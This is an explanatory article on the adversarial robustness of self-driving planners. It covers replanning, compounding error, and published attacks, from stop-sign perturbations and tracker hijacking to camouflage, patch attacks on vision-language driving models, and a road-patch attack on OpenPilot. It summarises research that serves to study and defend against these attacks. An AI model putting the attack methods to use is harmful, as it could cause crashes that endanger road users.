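# Adversarial robustness of driving planners that replan from sensor data

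## How a driving planner replans, and which errors new sensor data can correct

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep working when someone changes its input to make it fail. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. For a self-driving car, it may be a printed sheet lying on the road, a few altered pixels in a camera image, or interference in the camera's electronics. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, then has to work with the resulting data.

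Much of the early knowledge about adversarial perturbations comes from image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. A driving planner, by contrast, computes a new plan as new sensor data arrive, often several times a second, so the car drives only the beginning of each plan and a bad plan is soon replaced. This replanning works as a defence only if the next sensor reading exposes the error instead of repeating it.

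### One replanning cycle

*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving model for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The model is old, but researchers still attack it in experiments, and its planning cycle is easy to follow. Three cameras produce an image that spans 132 degrees ahead of the car. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points, and the software sorts those within 32 m ahead and 16 m to either side into a grid of cells 12.5 cm wide. A neural network called the encoder compresses the image and grid together into 512 numbers. A smaller network uses these numbers and the next goal on the route to produce four waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times.

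Two PID controllers, which are simple feedback rules, then convert the waypoints into driving commands. One uses the direction of the waypoints to set the steering. The other uses the spacing between them as a target speed and sets the throttle and brake. The cycle repeats with the new view after the car moves.

TransFuser is an end-to-end planner, in which a learned model maps sensor data to a path. Modular systems divide this work among components. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, one component detects objects and sends messages about them to a separate planning component (*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

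How far ahead a planner plans is separate from how often it replans. VAD, the planner that *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve, issues six waypoints half a second apart, so each plan covers three seconds. The time between plans varies a good deal. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran CARLA at 20 steps a second. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how driving models handle junctions, used three simulators built from recordings of real roads, one running at 4 steps a second and two at 10. It called several of the models only twice a second and held each plan in between. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 5 m in that half second.

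Replanning rates in simulation can also make a planner look faster than it is. VAD needs 132 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, so it can produce seven or eight plans a second, but not twenty. This delay doesn't show up in simulation because the simulator stops the clock while the planner computes, as Hu and colleagues point out.

The car's position, heading and speed always carry over from one cycle to the next, even when the software has no memory. TransFuser's network has almost no memory. It takes sensor data from a single moment because earlier studies had found that a history of observations may not improve a model that learns by imitation. UniAD, another end-to-end planner, reuses the bird's-eye map of its surroundings from the previous cycle. Modular systems commonly keep a list of tracked objects and their positions and speeds.

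The previous plan can carry over too. Apollo's planner refines its path both within a cycle and from one cycle to the next, according to *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018). Hu and colleagues shift the last chosen sequence of controls forward in time and use it as one of the starting guesses for the new one. Such continuity is useful because successive plans that disagree can make the steering unstable, as *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) notes. AutoVLA is a vision-language-action model, an end-to-end planner that also takes in text and may write out reasoning before it gives a path. It lacks this continuity because each call is independent of the one before. At junctions in one simulator, Gao and colleagues found that the point three seconds ahead on AutoVLA's plan jumped by a median of 0.66 m from one call to the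 next, against 0.12 m for a model called garage that planned equally often. The jumps were no larger in the turns that AutoVLA failed than in those it passed, so inconsistency alone did not explain its failures.

Memory of earlier frames can help or hinder an attacker. A false object can stay on a tracking list after the frame that put it there has passed, but a system that combines several frames can also use the good ones to override a bad one among them.

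### Tests with and without feedback

An open-loop test gives the planner recorded or fixed input and scores its plans, which do not affect the input it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plans and the planner receives sensor data from the car's new position, so errors can shrink or grow. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states. They can show, for example, that an attack shifts a plan by two metres, but not whether the next ten plans would have brought the car back.

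Open-loop and closed-loop test results differ greatly even with no attacker present. The benchmark NAVSIM scores a four-second plan made from one recorded frame. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes it as an attempt to approximate closed-loop judgement within an open-loop framework. Gao and colleagues tested four models on NAVSIM's turns, and the models produced successful plans in 86 to 95% of cases. In closed loop, the same models completed 9 to 68% of the turns, under a more lenient rule. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, also start from the observation that models with strong open-loop results often suffer cascading errors once they drive.

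*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why a planner's open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. An open-loop test places the planner in situations that a human driver reached, while in closed loop it must deal with situations that its own driving created. Recorded traffic does not respond to the planner. Open-loop scores often penalise a sensible plan only because the human chose a different one. The controller that follows the plan also affects the result, but the recording does not include it.

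That last reason also calls for caution in interpreting closed-loop tests. Gao and colleagues replaced one simulator's controller with a controller modelled on another simulator's, and a policy that had driven all 12 selected turns cleanly then drove 6 of them cleanly. The test covered one model and a small set of turns, but it means that how well a planner recovers in a test depends partly on the controller beneath it.

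### What kind of attacker

Attacks on planners differ in a few ways, and an experiment's results are hard to interpret without knowing these details. An attacker may tamper with the signal by altering the digital image directly, changing an object that the camera films, or exploiting the physics of the sensor. An adversarial patch, for instance, is a perturbation confined to a printed or displayed area in the camera's view. It also matters whether the car has a second source of information that the attack doesn't affect.

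Attacks also differ in duration. A transient perturbation lasts for one or a few replanning cycles. A sustained attack acts in every or nearly every cycle over a stretch of driving, while an intermittent attack acts in only some cycles, for example on one frame in four.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and can observe. An attack is white-box if it uses the internals of the attacked model and black-box if it doesn't. Most attacks follow a procedure set in advance, but an adaptive attack changes during the drive in response to what the car does.

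Sahu and colleagues' experiment shows how these choices combine. They corrupted the camera images but left the data from lidar, radar, satellite positioning, motion sensors and the speedometer unaltered. The attack was strictly black-box, meaning the attacker could neither inspect nor query the driving model, and it aimed to disrupt driving in general rather than cause a particular crash. They applied it at every step, every fourth step or every eleventh step, without adapting it to the car's response.

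Studies usually summarise such experiments as an attack success rate, the share of trials that meet the study's own criterion. That criterion may be a collision, a lane departure or only a planned path that is crooked enough, so rates from different studies are seldom comparable.

### A push and a false reading

When a gust of wind pushes a car half a metre to the left, working sensors detect the error and the next plan steers the car back. If an attacker makes the sensors report the same error while the car is in the middle of its lane, the planner responds in the same way and creates an error by steering the car to the right, away from the middle.

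A toy model makes the difference measurable. It is an illustration only, and it ignores the car's heading and every delay. Let e(t) be the car's distance from the lane centre at cycle t, in metres, and let b(t) be the false part of the measurement, so that the sensors report e(t) + b(t). In each cycle the car corrects a fraction k of what they report:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k(e(t) + b(t))

With k = 0.2 and ten cycles a second, replanning corrects most of the error if something pushes the car 1 m sideways and the sensors stay accurate. In that case b is zero and each cycle leaves 80% of the offset, so it falls to 0.8 m, then 0.64 m, then 0.51 m, and is about 0.11 m after one second.

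If the car starts in the middle and a single frame gives a false offset of 1 m, the car moves 0.2 m the wrong way. The next frame correctly shows this 0.2 m offset, so the car starts to correct it immediately, and the offset is below 0.05 m within 0.7 s.

If every frame contains the same false 1 m offset, the planner's corrections add up. The car is 0.2 m off centre after one cycle, 0.36 m after two and 0.89 m after one second. A car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.6 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so after one second it has crossed the line. The offset levels off at 1 m, where the true and false offsets cancel. The car then appears centred in the sensor data, so the planner has nothing left to correct.

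The final offset does not depend on k. With k = 0.5, the car would recover from a real push much faster, reducing the offset to about a millimetre after one second, but it would also follow the false reading faster, to the same 1 m offset. In this model, no setting of k speeds up recovery without also speeding up the response to a false reading, because the car has only one measurement and cannot tell a true offset from a false one. A second sensor or a map may therefore help more than a faster loop.

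An attack on one frame in four produces a mean offset of 0.25 m, with peaks near 0.34 m, and the car stays in its lane. Whether the errors fall on the same side matters as much as how many there are. If the one-metre error appears in every frame but switches sides each time, the car sways about 0.11 m either way. If the side is random in each frame, the offset has a standard deviation of about a third of a metre, and an occasional run of errors on the same side carries the car further.

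The 1 m limit holds only while b stays fixed. If an attacker watches the car and raises b as it drifts, so that the measured error stays at 1 m, the car moves another 0.2 m every cycle for as long as the attack lasts.

The toy model predicts that transient errors fade, that errors which agree from cycle to cycle add up until the car has moved by the full false amount, and that accurate frames dilute rare errors roughly in proportion to how rare they are. It is reasonable to expect the same in experiments on real planners, though there are good reasons to doubt that a learned planner will always behave this way.

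### Why a learned planner may behave otherwise

On an ordinary approach road, learned planners recover from small disturbances, but slowly. Gao and colleagues started cars 25 m before a junction, displaced sideways by 0.5 m, turned by 3 degrees, or 1 m/s too fast or too slow. The heading and speed errors were largely gone by 10 m before the junction, but in most models between a fifth and a half of the sideways displacement remained at the entry, and in AutoVLA two thirds did. Even at 8 m/s, driving those 25 m takes about three seconds, so k = 0.2 at ten cycles a second assumes faster correction than these planners achieved.

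Recovery became unreliable at the junction itself. The researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to turns that a model normally passed. Rotation toward the inside of the turn made garage fail 3 of 17 turns and the researchers' own model 5 of 27. WA-JEPA, a planner that also predicts how the scene will develop, failed 14 of 44 when the car was rotated toward the outside. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused 1 failure in 176 runs, but that is a very small shift, whereas an uncorrected heading error of 4 degrees carries a car 0.7 m sideways over the next 10 m. The toy model does not include heading, so it cannot show this effect.

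In an experiment closer to a transient attack, Gao and colleagues replaced the plan with a wrong one for half a second inside the junction, then returned control to the planner. By then the car had moved no more than 0.1 m but had turned 3 to 6 degrees. When the wrong plan aimed toward the inside of the turn, garage failed 6 of 16 turns and the researchers' model failed 11 of 27. All of garage's failures came after it had regained control and had accurate sensor data, so in those turns its new plans did not undo the effect of the disturbance.

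Faster replanning did not help either. Giving garage a new plan at every simulator step rescued 3 of 12 failed turns, while a meaningless change of similar size rescued 4. Rotating each plan by the car's heading error rescued 36 of 71, while the same rotation with a random sign rescued 3. The median heading error was 0.7 degrees per call in one simulator and 1.8 in another. There were enough corrections, but each was slightly too small or pointed slightly the wrong way.

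#### Compounding error

Most learned planners imitate recorded drivers. Good drivers seldom stray far from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return to it. This leads to compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the planner into a situation its training data barely cover, where it errs more and drifts further away. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces awareness of this problem to Pomerleau's 1988 work, at the start of imitation learning.

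Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it. The toy car with its fixed k has the second property. They proved that on some of these systems, with smooth and predictable experts, any smooth, deterministic imitator has a larger error in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

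The proof uses two different systems that both fit the recordings, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system and would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it faces, and any policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy, because the passive system's errors did not accumulate. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time, without using new data in between, did better than the same kind of policy correcting itself at every step.

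So feedback through a learned policy can amplify an error that would otherwise have died out. The theorem concerns constructed worst cases, and real driving may amplify errors less. The same paper proves that plain imitation avoids this amplification when the expert's data spread widely enough around the usual path. Gao and colleagues took a more direct measurement for driving. When they placed garage at positions from the human drive, 2 to 3% of its plans inside junctions strayed more than a metre from the human path two seconds ahead, compared with 12% when it drove there by itself. The first wrong plan usually came while the car was still close to the human path, so a planner can go wrong without being far outside its training data.

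One remedy, known as DAgger, is to let the planner drive during training and have a teacher label the situations it gets into. In one simulator, a round of training on recorded drives followed by DAgger raised the share of turns that Gao and colleagues' own model passed from 19% to 76%. Another remedy is recovery data, for which the trainers deliberately push the car off its line and label the way back. With this data, the model recovered from 23 of 27 injected pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained for equally long, but it drove no better on turns without a push.

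The recovery training also made the model more vulnerable to attacks on the navigation route, because it had learned to recover from pushes by relying on that route. When the researchers displaced the route by 1.75 m, the model's plan moved by 38% of that distance, twice as much as the control's. In the toy model, k represents this trade-off between correcting real pushes and resisting a false signal. After further training in which the route was often wrong, the model could avoid the trade-off because it also had the camera image. It still repaired 21 of 27 pushes and followed a displaced route no more than the control did.

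#### Uneven responses and memory

The toy car always responds to the reported error with the same proportionality constant, k. A neural network's response can be close to zero for one input and abrupt for another. DrivoR, which generates 64 candidate plans and selects one with a learned score, is a clear example. When it approached junctions at a median of 8.6 m/s and missed the turn, its turn command shifted the plan by 15 degrees or more on 1% of steps. Below 3 m/s, the command caused shifts that large on a quarter of steps. An attacker who found the sensitive moments could have far more effect with one frame than the toy model allows, while a sustained attack at other moments might have no effect. The prediction about dilution relies on averages over many frames, which are a poor guide when the response varies this much.

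The remaining difference is that the toy model has no memory of past readings, so once a false reading ends, only the car's displacement persists. A tracking list, a stored map or a previous plan can preserve the error itself for longer. Controllers can have memory too. For example, those of the rule-based driver that generated TransFuser's training data use a running average over 40 steps.

A brief disturbance can leave even a planner with no memory stuck. In recorded traffic, a car that is standing still usually stays still, so a model that imitates such recordings may never start again once it has stopped. Chitta and colleagues call this the inertia problem. Their workaround waits until the car has not moved for 55 seconds, then makes it creep forward for 1.5 seconds if the lidar detects nothing directly ahead. A false obstacle that appears for an instant could therefore hold a car with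 this workaround for most of a minute.

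## Adversarial objects seen many times: from the stop-sign dispute to moving camouflage

The idea that a moving car recovers from an adversarial object as its camera captures more views dates from 2017. Researchers had recently shown that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone, but those photographs were taken from close up and almost straight on. A car's camera records a stop sign from many distances and angles as the car passes. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a perturbation that worked in some of these views would fail in most of them, so the car would make the right decision most of the time.

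### Stop signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues took 100 photographs of stop signs, cropped them to the sign and altered each in three ways meant to stop YOLO, a widely used object detector, from detecting anything. They printed the originals and the altered versions on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres. They calculated a destruction rate, the share of perturbations that fooled the detector as digital images but no longer did so when photographed. The kind of perturbation that held up best at 0.5 m had a destruction rate of 32% at that distance and 86% at 1.5 m.

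These perturbations were patterns too fine for a camera of fixed resolution to capture from a distance. Perturbations made against a sign classifier were coarser, and one kind worked better from farther away. At 0.5 m, the classifier recognized signs altered this way 70% as often as unaltered signs, but at 1.5 m only 23% as often. Each perturbation therefore worked best at a particular distance, which was not always the closest.

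The researchers also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO running at two frames a second. In one run, the detector labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They argued that a majority vote over recent frames would remove such errors.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A person drove the car, so no planner acted on the detections. Two frames at that rate are a second of driving. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so a majority vote over frames like those would have reported no sign with or without an attack. Voting also works only if the errors differ from frame to frame, but Lu and colleagues observed that "detector errors are quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". Most importantly, none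 of their three attacks was designed to survive a change of view. They left open whether anyone could build an attack that would, and suggested that adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity if no one could.

### Perturbations optimised over many views

An answer came in the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the change of view into the search for the perturbation. An attacker normally looks for an altered image x′ that makes a wrong label y as probable as possible while staying close to the original x. With their method, expectation over transformation, the attacker instead optimises an average over a chosen range of views:

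maximise over x′: E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance or lighting, or a printer's colour error, and E is the average over the distribution from which the attacker draws t. The first term is high when the classifier assigns the wrong label across the whole range of transformations. The second term penalises visible change, where d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the transformation and λ sets the weight of that difference.

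For 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in an average of 96.4% of random views. For 200 textures on simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. The attack was less reliable on a 3D-printed baseball, which the classifier gave the intended label "espresso" in 59 photographs and a correct label in 10.

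So adversarial patterns can survive a change of view, but Athalye and colleagues used a narrower range of views than a car encounters on the road. Their flat images varied in size by a factor of about 1.6 and their simulated camera distance by a factor of 1.2, while a sign grows tenfold in the image as a car approaches from 30 m to 3 m. They offered no guarantee outside the chosen range and noted that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. They also attacked a classifier, which receives a picture of one object, whereas a detector must first find the object in the scene.

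*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) included a drive-by test, in which perturbed stop signs were filmed from a moving car and the sign was cropped from every tenth frame and given to a classifier. One subtle pattern produced the intended wrong label every time, and another that resembled abstract art did so in 84.8% of frames. Lu's group responded in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which tested the signs on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and found that they fooled neither. Detectors locate the edges of a sign imprecisely, so the group argued that a pattern would have to work across a wide range of scales, angles and crops, and wrote that "there is currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

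Two months later, three of the four authors published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their perturbations fooled both detectors across sequences of digitally altered images, but had to be large. They also made physical objects that fooled detectors, though less reliably. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that these objects failed in most of a sequence.

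Stronger physical attacks followed. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes an attack on Faster R-CNN that uses patterned stop signs. A person would probably notice the patterns but still recognize the stop sign. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that made a detector miss a real stop sign from varying distances and perspectives. Among the road tests that Jia and colleagues cited, the highest attack success rate was 72%, with the car moving at a constant 30 km/h.

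*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a different objection, that an attacker can much more easily put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good reason not to treat the stop sign as the main test of a car's security. The objection is weaker for attacks that make another vehicle vanish or appear to move, because a planner has to rely on the perceived positions of other vehicles.

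### How memory filters errors and prolongs them

The majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed is a simple form of memory, and commercial sign-recognition systems have a stronger one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that these systems commonly remember a sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, because a single correct detection may be enough for the system to remember it. This memory should also help an attacker who wants to create a false sign, since the system would remember that too.

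Other vehicles move, so the software must keep updating its list of tracked objects, called tracks. For each track, a typical tracker predicts where the vehicle will be in the next frame, looks for a detection that overlaps the prediction, and uses it to correct the estimated position and velocity. The tracker starts a new track only after H frames of steady detection, which filters out brief false objects. It ends an old one only after R frames without a match, which keeps the track through brief gaps in detection. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of H = 6 and R = 60, or 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds.

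With these settings, an attacker who only suppresses detections has to do so in 60 consecutive frames to erase a tracked car. Jia and colleagues took this to require a success rate above 98%, based on 59 frames out of 60. Successive frames are not independent, because at 30 km/h the car moves only 28 cm between them, and a pattern that works from one position will often work from the next. If they were independent, even a 98.3% success rate would produce 60 successes in a row only 36% of the time, and the 72% from the road test would do so about three times in a billion. Because frames are related, it is hard to tell from the average success rate how long an attack can last without a break.

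Jia and colleagues avoided the need for a long run of frames with an attack they called tracker hijacking. For one or a few frames, the attack replaces the detection of the real vehicle with a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false detection to the existing track and calculates a sideways velocity from it. When the attack ends, the detector finds the real vehicle again, but the track may have moved too far away to match it. If so, the tracker keeps the old track for R frames, though no vehicle is there, and doesn't list the real vehicle until the detector has found it in H frames.

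The test used 20 recorded clips. In half, the aim was to make a parked vehicle appear to move into the road, and in the other half, to make a vehicle ahead appear to leave it. The attack needed two to three attacked frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for an attack on detection alone. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave to new detections.

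An attack lasting a tenth of a second could thus leave a false vehicle in the system for two seconds. A planner that replans ten times a second would make 20 plans in that time, each with a new camera image but with the false vehicle still on the list.

Jia and colleagues also tried R = 5 and H = 2, and hijacking still took only two to three frames. With this shorter memory, the false vehicle would last just a sixth of a second, but an attacker could erase a real one by suppressing it for five frames instead of 60. Raising H filters out more false detections but keeps a real vehicle off the list for longer after a hijacking.

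The experiment measured the attack's effects only as far as the tracker. The attack succeeded if the real vehicle no longer matched an existing track. The researchers digitally altered recorded images, so no car braked or steered. They warned that a vehicle missing for 0.2 seconds could lead to a rear-end crash. At 15 m/s, the car behind travels 3 m in that time, so the danger depends heavily on the gap between the cars.

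### Small errors that make a planner crash

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest perception errors that would cause a collision. They tested two conventional planners in five CARLA scenarios. They left the images unaltered and shifted, rotated or deleted entries in the list of detected vehicles before it reached the tracker. They first deleted a vehicle for the whole drive, then shortened the deletion to roughly the briefest that still caused a crash. A random search then restored some detections with small errors in position and heading, keeping a change only if the perception score improved and the car still crashed.

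Very small detection errors were sometimes enough to cause a crash. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the car crashed after one missed detection out of 390, with a mean position error of 6 cm. Following another car in a lane was harder to disrupt. The best-scoring failure there had 63 missed detections out of 473 and a mean position error of about half a metre. The researchers had previously tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. Some failures resembled hijacking, in that a series of small shifts misled the tracker.

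They then added random noise to the errors, switching some detections on or off and moving others. As the noise increased, the share of cases that still ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores fell more slowly. The failures were therefore relatively isolated, and many errors of similar size around them caused no crash.

A new frame with a slightly different error does not necessarily prevent a crash, because each isolated failure is a sequence of errors that spans a whole manoeuvre. In these simulations, the car replanned from its new position but still crashed, because the sequence already contained the errors that its later plans would use. Isolation makes such a crash unlikely to happen by chance, and it makes an attack difficult for someone who cannot control the errors precisely.

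The search itself may also explain part of the isolation. It kept improving the perception score as long as the car still crashed, so it tended to end near the edge of a region of failures, where a small change can easily prevent the crash. An attacker who wanted a reliable crash would look for errors well inside such a region, much as expectation over transformation optimizes patterns to work across many views. Sadeghi and colleagues did not search for such errors, and they noted that nobody can yet calculate how likely dangerous errors are overall.

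They called their simulation open-loop because the other vehicles followed precomputed courses and could not brake to avoid a crash. In these scenarios, they saw very little difference from a full simulation. The attacked car, however, followed its own new plans, so the test was closed-loop for that car.

### Recent attacks designed to last

Several newer studies measure how long an attack's effect lasts or try to make it last longer. The four described here all score frames from recorded or predetermined drives, so the car's reaction could not change later frames.

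*Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, CVPR 2025) describes an attack on the component that forecasts where other vehicles will go. In its scenario, small objects beside a parked vehicle distort the vehicle's apparent position and heading in the lidar data, and the component predicts that the vehicle will pull into the road. An earlier attack distorted only the latest of the five positions that the component uses, so the four undistorted positions could dilute the effect. Yu and colleagues aimed to distort five consecutive frames.

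The test reran the forecast and the planner at each of four time steps in 50 recorded scenes, and counted a collision if the two vehicles overlapped at any future time step. The collision rates at the four steps were 38%, 58%, 52% and 64%, compared with 26%, 10%, 24% and 42% for the earlier attack. When the same object positions were tried on a different prediction model, without using its internals, the rate at the last step fell from 64% to 26%, about the same as the earlier attack's 28% on that model.

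The earlier, single-frame attack also depended on the car being in exactly the right place. Without an attack, the forecast for the parked vehicle was on average 8.9 m from the car's planned path. The earlier attack reduced this distance to 7.2 m, but when the car was 10 cm from the expected spot, the distance was 10.3 m, which is more than with no attack. With the new attack, the distance stayed at or below about 7.5 m even when the car was a metre from the expected spot. A car that braked or swerved slightly might therefore escape the earlier attack but not the new one. The study could not test this directly because the recorded car stayed on its original path regardless of the planner's output.

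The attack in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the changing view that Lu and colleagues had expected to defeat a perturbation. A fixed pattern on a vehicle's body makes a camera-based detector misjudge the vehicle's position, and the error grows as the viewing angle changes. Over three consecutive frames, the average error increased from 0.12 m to 0.29 m and then 0.52 m. A tracker converts these errors into apparent sideways motion, so the system forecasts that the vehicle is cutting in. In the toy model, this corresponds to a false reading b that grows from cycle to cycle.

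Ju and colleagues rendered the camouflage into recorded scenes and connected the detectors to two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. The planners braked hard, at 3 m/s² or more, in 55% and 62% of cases on average. The highest rate, 87.5%, came from eight scenes with a van, and the researchers tested the pattern on the same scenes they had used to optimise it.

How the error grows seems to matter as well as its size. Removing the part of the optimisation that made the error increase in even steps cut the final error by a quarter, from 0.68 m to 0.51 m. Hard braking fell proportionally more, from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of software and from 65% to 41.7% with the other. This comparison is not conclusive, because another variant had a smaller final error that grew steadily in even fewer cases, and it still caused hard braking 47% and 48% of the time.

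A pattern optimised for one detector shifted the position reported by another by no more than 0.13 m in the final frame, so an attacker would need access to the car's own detector or a very similar one. The test covered only three frames, and the illusion might not last once the car brakes in response, because braking changes the relative motion of the two vehicles and therefore how fast the viewing angle changes.

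#### Vision-language driving models

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that describe a scene in words and recommend an action, in CARLA. In one scenario, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk at 30 km/h, with an adversarial patch on a nearby bus shelter. In the other, it drives at 85 km/h past a patch on a billboard, with a concrete barrier to the car's right. The researchers took a frame every half second and checked whether the model recommended accelerating toward the pedestrian or turning right toward the barrier.

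With a patch, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 73.5 to 76% of frames, while without one they gave inappropriate recommendations in 3.8 to 6.3%. The longest unbroken run of failures averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or more than three seconds of driving. Fernandez and colleagues pointed out that a filter that waits for three to five frames to agree would not remove errors that last this long.

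Lu and colleagues were partly right about distance. The patches failed beyond 30 m and closer than 5 m, where they appeared too small or too distorted. But they worked between 10 and 25 m, where the car has to decide whether to brake or steer, and a pattern that works in those views can affect the decision even if it fails in most others.

Memory may also have prolonged these failures. LeapVAD, which retrieves stored examples to guide its answers, had the longest runs, and OmniDrive, which the researchers describe as processing each frame independently, had the shortest. But the difference was only about one frame, and the researchers did not test LeapVAD without its memory. The exact run lengths are also somewhat uncertain. LeapVAD's average run with the billboard was 7.8 frames, but a car at a constant 85 km/h covers the 80 m from which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, enough for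 only about seven frames.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) used the same models and scenarios to measure how much of the car's approach a patch affected. In the crosswalk scenario, a patch optimised for the model under test pushed its output in the intended direction in 78.5 to 89.1% of frames. Patches optimised for a different model did so in 64.7 to 79.4%, so an attacker might not need to know which model a car uses. Combining the predictions of several models lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points but left it at 58 to 64%. The researchers ran only five trials per scenario for each pairing of patch and model.

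These percentages don't show when the good frames occurred. If one frame in five is good and the good frames are evenly spaced, the car gets a correct recommendation every 2.5 seconds. If they all come at the beginning, while the patch is still far away, the car gets none when it has to brake.

Both papers describe their experiments as closed-loop, but their methods consist of sampling frames as the car approaches the patch and scoring the model's recommendations, which did not affect the car's steering or speed. A car that turned toward the barrier would soon have had a different view of the billboard, which might have ended the attack. A car that accelerated toward the crosswalk would have passed the patch sooner but had less time to stop for the pedestrian.

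## A patterned road patch against a production lane-centring system

The four recent attacks described above used frames that the car's steering could not change. An older experiment, reported in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020; published at USENIX Security 2021), included the effect of steering on later frames. It tested an attack on the lane centring in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that owners could then install in more than 80 car models. Lane centring steers the car along the middle of its lane while a human driver watches the road, ready to take over.

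The attack used a patch on the road with grey markings that resembled dirt. OpenPilot located the lane again in every camera frame, 20 times a second, so it had a chance to correct each error in the next frame.

### Why one bad frame did almost nothing

Sato and colleagues mainly tested the version of OpenPilot released in December 2019. Its neural network turned each frame into three curves: the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted path. OpenPilot averaged these curves into a desired path, giving more weight to those with higher confidence scores. A controller then calculated the steering angle needed to follow that path.

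The software also limited the steering rate to 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. A successful attack on one frame might produce a demand for 90 degrees, but the steering could turn only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived. Sato and colleagues calculated that this would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph (72 km/h). The car would drift a little further before the steering straightened, but an accurate next frame would start the correction at once. Replanning, helped by the steering limit, was therefore a good defence against transient perturbations in this system.

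An attacker needed far more than that to push the car out of its lane. In a 3.6 m highway lane, the test car had 0.735 m to spare on each side, slightly less than the car in the toy model because this figure includes the mirrors. In a 2.7 m lane on a local road, it had 0.285 m. The patch had to bend the detected lane in the same direction in frame after frame, but if the car steered left, its camera recorded the next frames from further left and at a different angle. The same group had already identified this dependence between frames in a preliminary study, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), in which the car left its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds.

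### Optimising over the views that the attack causes

Expectation over transformation prepares a pattern for a random range of views. Sato and colleagues instead predicted the views that their own attack would produce. They started with a recording of an ordinary drive along the road, without a patch, and worked through it one frame at a time. If S(t) is the car's position, heading and speed at frame t, and P is the patch, the calculation is:

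view(t) = recorded frame t, shifted and rotated to match S(t), with P added

steering(t) = OpenPilot's response to view(t)

S(t+1) = motion model(S(t), steering(t))

The motion model is a short set of equations that gives the car's next position from its speed and steering angle. The researchers produced the new view by converting the recorded image to a view from above, shifting and turning it, and converting it back. This left gaps at the edges of the image, but the network used only the central part, which stayed complete even after a shift of 1 m and a turn of 10 degrees.

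The optimisation repeatedly changed the pattern to make the car drift faster, then recalculated how the car would move in response. Each change aimed to increase the sideways slope of the desired path, summed over all the frames. The optimisation could not work directly on the steering angle, because there was no way to calculate through the controller how a small change in the image would alter that angle.

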